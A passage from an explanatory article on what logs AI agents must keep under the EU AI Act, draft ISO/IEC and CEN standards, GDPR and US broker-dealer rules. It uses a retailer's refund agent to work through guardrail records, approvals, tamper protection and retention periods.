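The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organization that uses it. A retailer that builds an agent for its own staff is both the provider and the deployer.

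One well-designed log can serve all three purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests recording every inference, meaning each run of the model, with its accompanying data. Engineers can then find the inputs that caused bad behavior, notice when results drift and monitor daily operation. The institute also recommends keeping records of experiments and datasets so that engineers can trace a fault back to training data. A retailer that rents its model can't trace faults that far, so it has to rely more on the version fields.

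Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that, where relevant, describe how to collect, store and interpret the logs. For the systems in earlier sections, the instructions would have to explain whether "blocked" describes a guardrail's verdict or what the user saw, which events are off by default, and how to find the stored text from a content reference.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the retailer rents its agent from a software company, the two companies will each hold some of the logs, and each may assume that the other has the guardrail decisions. The contract should specify who keeps which events.

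A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Article 12 lists specific contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Its log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use
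- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identities of the people who verified the result.

The third item leaves out passers-by who matched nobody, which protects them but also limits what an investigator can learn. A log of matches can reveal false alarms but not how many wanted people the system missed, just as a guardrail log that contains only blocks can't show what got through. The fourth item is the only part of Article 12 that requires the log to identify a reviewer. The article doesn't expressly require the instalment agent's log to identify the person who approved a plan.

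### What the Act leaves open

For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which fields serve the three purposes. The Act doesn't prescribe a format either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual system log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors is insufficient for compliance when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. That is a good reason to record approvals and what the approver saw, but the paper's reading goes further than the Act, which requires only events "relevant" to the three purposes. A provider could therefore justify a shorter list.

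Article 12 also doesn't mention tampering. A writer for Help Net Security, who is building a tool that signs agents' actions, argues that a log somebody can silently alter has no value as evidence. Such a log can still have some value, because the retailer's bank statement could confirm a payment recorded in an ordinary database. But Article 21 strengthens the argument, because it lets authorities ask a provider for its logs, so they may be judging a company on records it could have edited.

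The wording of Article 12 is evidence against a general requirement to protect logs from alteration. The article specifies four items that biometric systems must log, so it could have been equally specific about alteration, but it doesn't mention it. Two of its three purposes for logging concern monitoring by companies that run or supply the system, and an engineer looking for drift doesn't need proof that no colleague has tampered with the logs. The Act also calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which suggests that the necessary protection varies with the stakes.

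The second reading seems better. A provider has to protect its logs well enough for their purposes. For a system that decides on credit or benefits, this may well include making alterations detectable, but the Act doesn't prescribe a hash chain or signatures. Help Net Security suggests that any scheme with outside keys and a verifiable chain of receipts will meet the aim of Article 12, but signed records can still leave out events that the three purposes require.

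### Two standards still in draft

Technical standards are meant to fill these gaps. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to design a logging system, and the European standard EN 18229-1 connects logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO and its European counterpart, CEN, divide the work this way to avoid writing the same standard twice.

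The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers the design of the logging system, the triggers for logging, the information to log, and storage and access. An annex gives a sample data structure. The triggers fall into three groups, which fit the refund reasonably well:

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | software error, unusual input, user request, outcome of the request | the customer's message; the payment |
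| Automated monitoring | attack, unwanted bias, input outside the system's domain, model drift | a detector finds hidden instructions in the message |
| Human oversight | a person intervenes | the staff member's decision |

A log entry can include a time, a source, an event code, a severity level and a "payload", which is the data itself. The payload could hold the £180 and the approver's name, or neither. Links between events are required only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The design clause recommends timestamps, but VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists them among the contents that logs must capture. Details may have changed in the final draft.

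VDE's list of required contents mostly covers errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. Those fields are useful when a service crashes, but they would add little to a record of the £240 refund, where both companies' software reported success.

The draft is stricter about documentation. Providers must justify their criteria for which events to log, the precision of their timestamps, and any limits they set for privacy or storage. They must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log. A provider would therefore have to decide in advance whether, for example, an agent may keep paying refunds it can't record.

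EN 18229-1 starts from the purposes in Article 12. The May 2026 draft, in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has separate clauses on events that help analyze hazardous situations, events that indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring by providers and deployers. Another part lists the four items for biometric systems. The draft's general examples of events, such as temperature readings, device states and processor use, come more from industrial systems than from language models.

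Its definition of an event is more useful here because it includes an expected change that doesn't happen. An approval that never arrived would count, so a provider could log "no decision by 14:16" instead of leaving a gap, which might also mean that a record was lost.

The definition of harm covers damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of these. The definition would include a discriminatory refusal of credit but would not normally include an overpayment of £60.

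If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. For example, age discrimination in refusals of instalment plans may appear only when somebody compares a year of decisions, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own.

Neither standard gives a company legal protection yet. According to Smith, by 5 June ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage and EN 18229-1 was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as a project. CEN plans to publish EN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027, which would leave companies about six months before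 the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

Under Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a standard creates a presumption that a system complies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then have to disprove compliance. CEN marks EN 18229-1 "Not Harmonized", so it doesn't create this presumption. The draft also relies on three other standards, including ISO/IEC 24970 and the quality management standard EN 18286, which EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes as one of the first building blocks of the wider set.

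### Logs as personal data

A customer's message is personal data, and so is the name of the staff member who approved the refund. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore applies to most of these logs, and the UK has kept largely the same rules. Three of its principles limit what a company may log:

- **Purpose limitation** means that the company decides why it needs a record before collecting it and doesn't reuse it for something incompatible. Approval times kept to investigate refunds shouldn't become a ranking of staff by speed.
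- **Data minimisation** restricts each record to what that purpose requires. Checking the £100 rule, for example, doesn't take the customer's explanation of why the coat didn't fit.
- **Storage limitation** requires the company to delete or anonymize the data once the purpose has ended. "It might be useful one day" isn't a retention period.

The AI Act doesn't override these principles. Its six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 requires a log of relevant events but not the full conversation, which reduces the conflict between the Act and data-protection law. The provider of the instalment agent could log the income figure, the score, the versions, the result and the reviewer, and keep the chat in a separate store with a shorter retention period.

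Minimising the personal data in a log makes discrimination harder to detect. Without customers' ages, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent refuses older people more often. Orrick reports that the July amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases. A company could give the age data to a small team that tests for bias and leave them out of the log that other staff read.

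Customers also have a right to have their data erased, but a company may refuse where a law requires it to keep the data or where it needs the data for a legal claim. For a high-risk system, the Act's logging duty can be that legal requirement. The duty doesn't cover the refund agent, so the retailer needs another reason to refuse for each type of record.

### A retention schedule for one refund

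Suppose the retailer is a private UK company whose financial year ends on 31 December, and it pays the £180 refund correctly on 5 March 2026. Its own figures show that 99% of refund complaints arrive within 150 days. It could set these dates:

| Record | Delete after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timings and retries | 4 April 2026 | engineers normally find faults within 30 days |
| Customer's message, full prompt, completion, reasoning, text on the approval screen | 1 September 2026 | 150 days for complaints and 30 to open a case |
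| Guardrail decision and approval: call identifier, limit, rule version, verdict, staff member, times | 30 September 2027 | auditors may test the £100 rule until the year's accounts are due, nine months after the year ends |
| Payment: order, amount, time, reference | 31 December 2032 | UK companies generally have to keep accounting records for six years after the financial year |
| Refund policy, system prompt and rules, by version | when the last record that refers to them expires | they contain no customer data, and the other records are hard to interpret without them |

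The complaint figures are invented, and a real retailer should use its own. If it sells furniture that customers order months ahead, 180 days may be too short.

The approval is the hardest record to set a retention period for. Deleting it in 2027 would leave a payment record for five more years with no way to identify who approved the payment. Keeping every approver's name until 2032 would help with a late fraud case, but it would also create a detailed seven-year record of employees' work. A compromise is to copy "approved by staff, limit £180, rule version 3" into the payment record and delete the name in 2027. An auditor could then see that the software recorded an approval, but could not identify the approver to ask about it.

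If the customer asks the retailer on 20 March to erase everything, the retailer keeps the payment record because tax law requires it. It can probably keep the approval until the audit, since it still has a specific use for that record. Keeping the message text is harder to justify if the customer agrees that the right amount arrived, so the retailer should delete the text, along with the copies at its gateway and monitoring service, and log the deletion.

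If the payment company had paid £240 instead, the retailer could keep the text for as long as the dispute lasted. Staff should place a hold on that one trace, record who ordered it and why, and limit access to those handling the case. A court order could impose a much wider hold, as OpenAI found. Without an end date or a regular review, a hold can easily become permanent. When the hold ends, the original deletion dates should apply again, and software should delete anything already overdue.

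### Stricter rules for American brokers

US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, have far less freedom to choose. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and some trading records for six years. A chatbot's reply to a customer about an order would normally count as such a communication, so a broker would keep it about six times as long as the retailer keeps its chats.

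Unlike Article 12, the same rule explicitly addresses the alteration of records. Firms can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they can instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and that can recreate the original. Either way, a broker can't delete a customer's message early just because the customer asks.

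A companion rule, 17a-3, requires the record of a customer's order to show its terms, the account, when the firm received and entered it, the price, and who entered or accepted it. The rule covers orders the firm never executed as well as those it did. By contrast, OpenTelemetry's default settings lose the details of a tool call that a guardrail blocks.

These rules predate AI agents, so their required fields don't include the model, the prompt version or the tool call behind an order. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, told firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Its December 2025 oversight report suggests firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. These are only suggestions, so a broker could record every field that 17a-3 requires and still be unable to explain why its agent proposed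 a trade.
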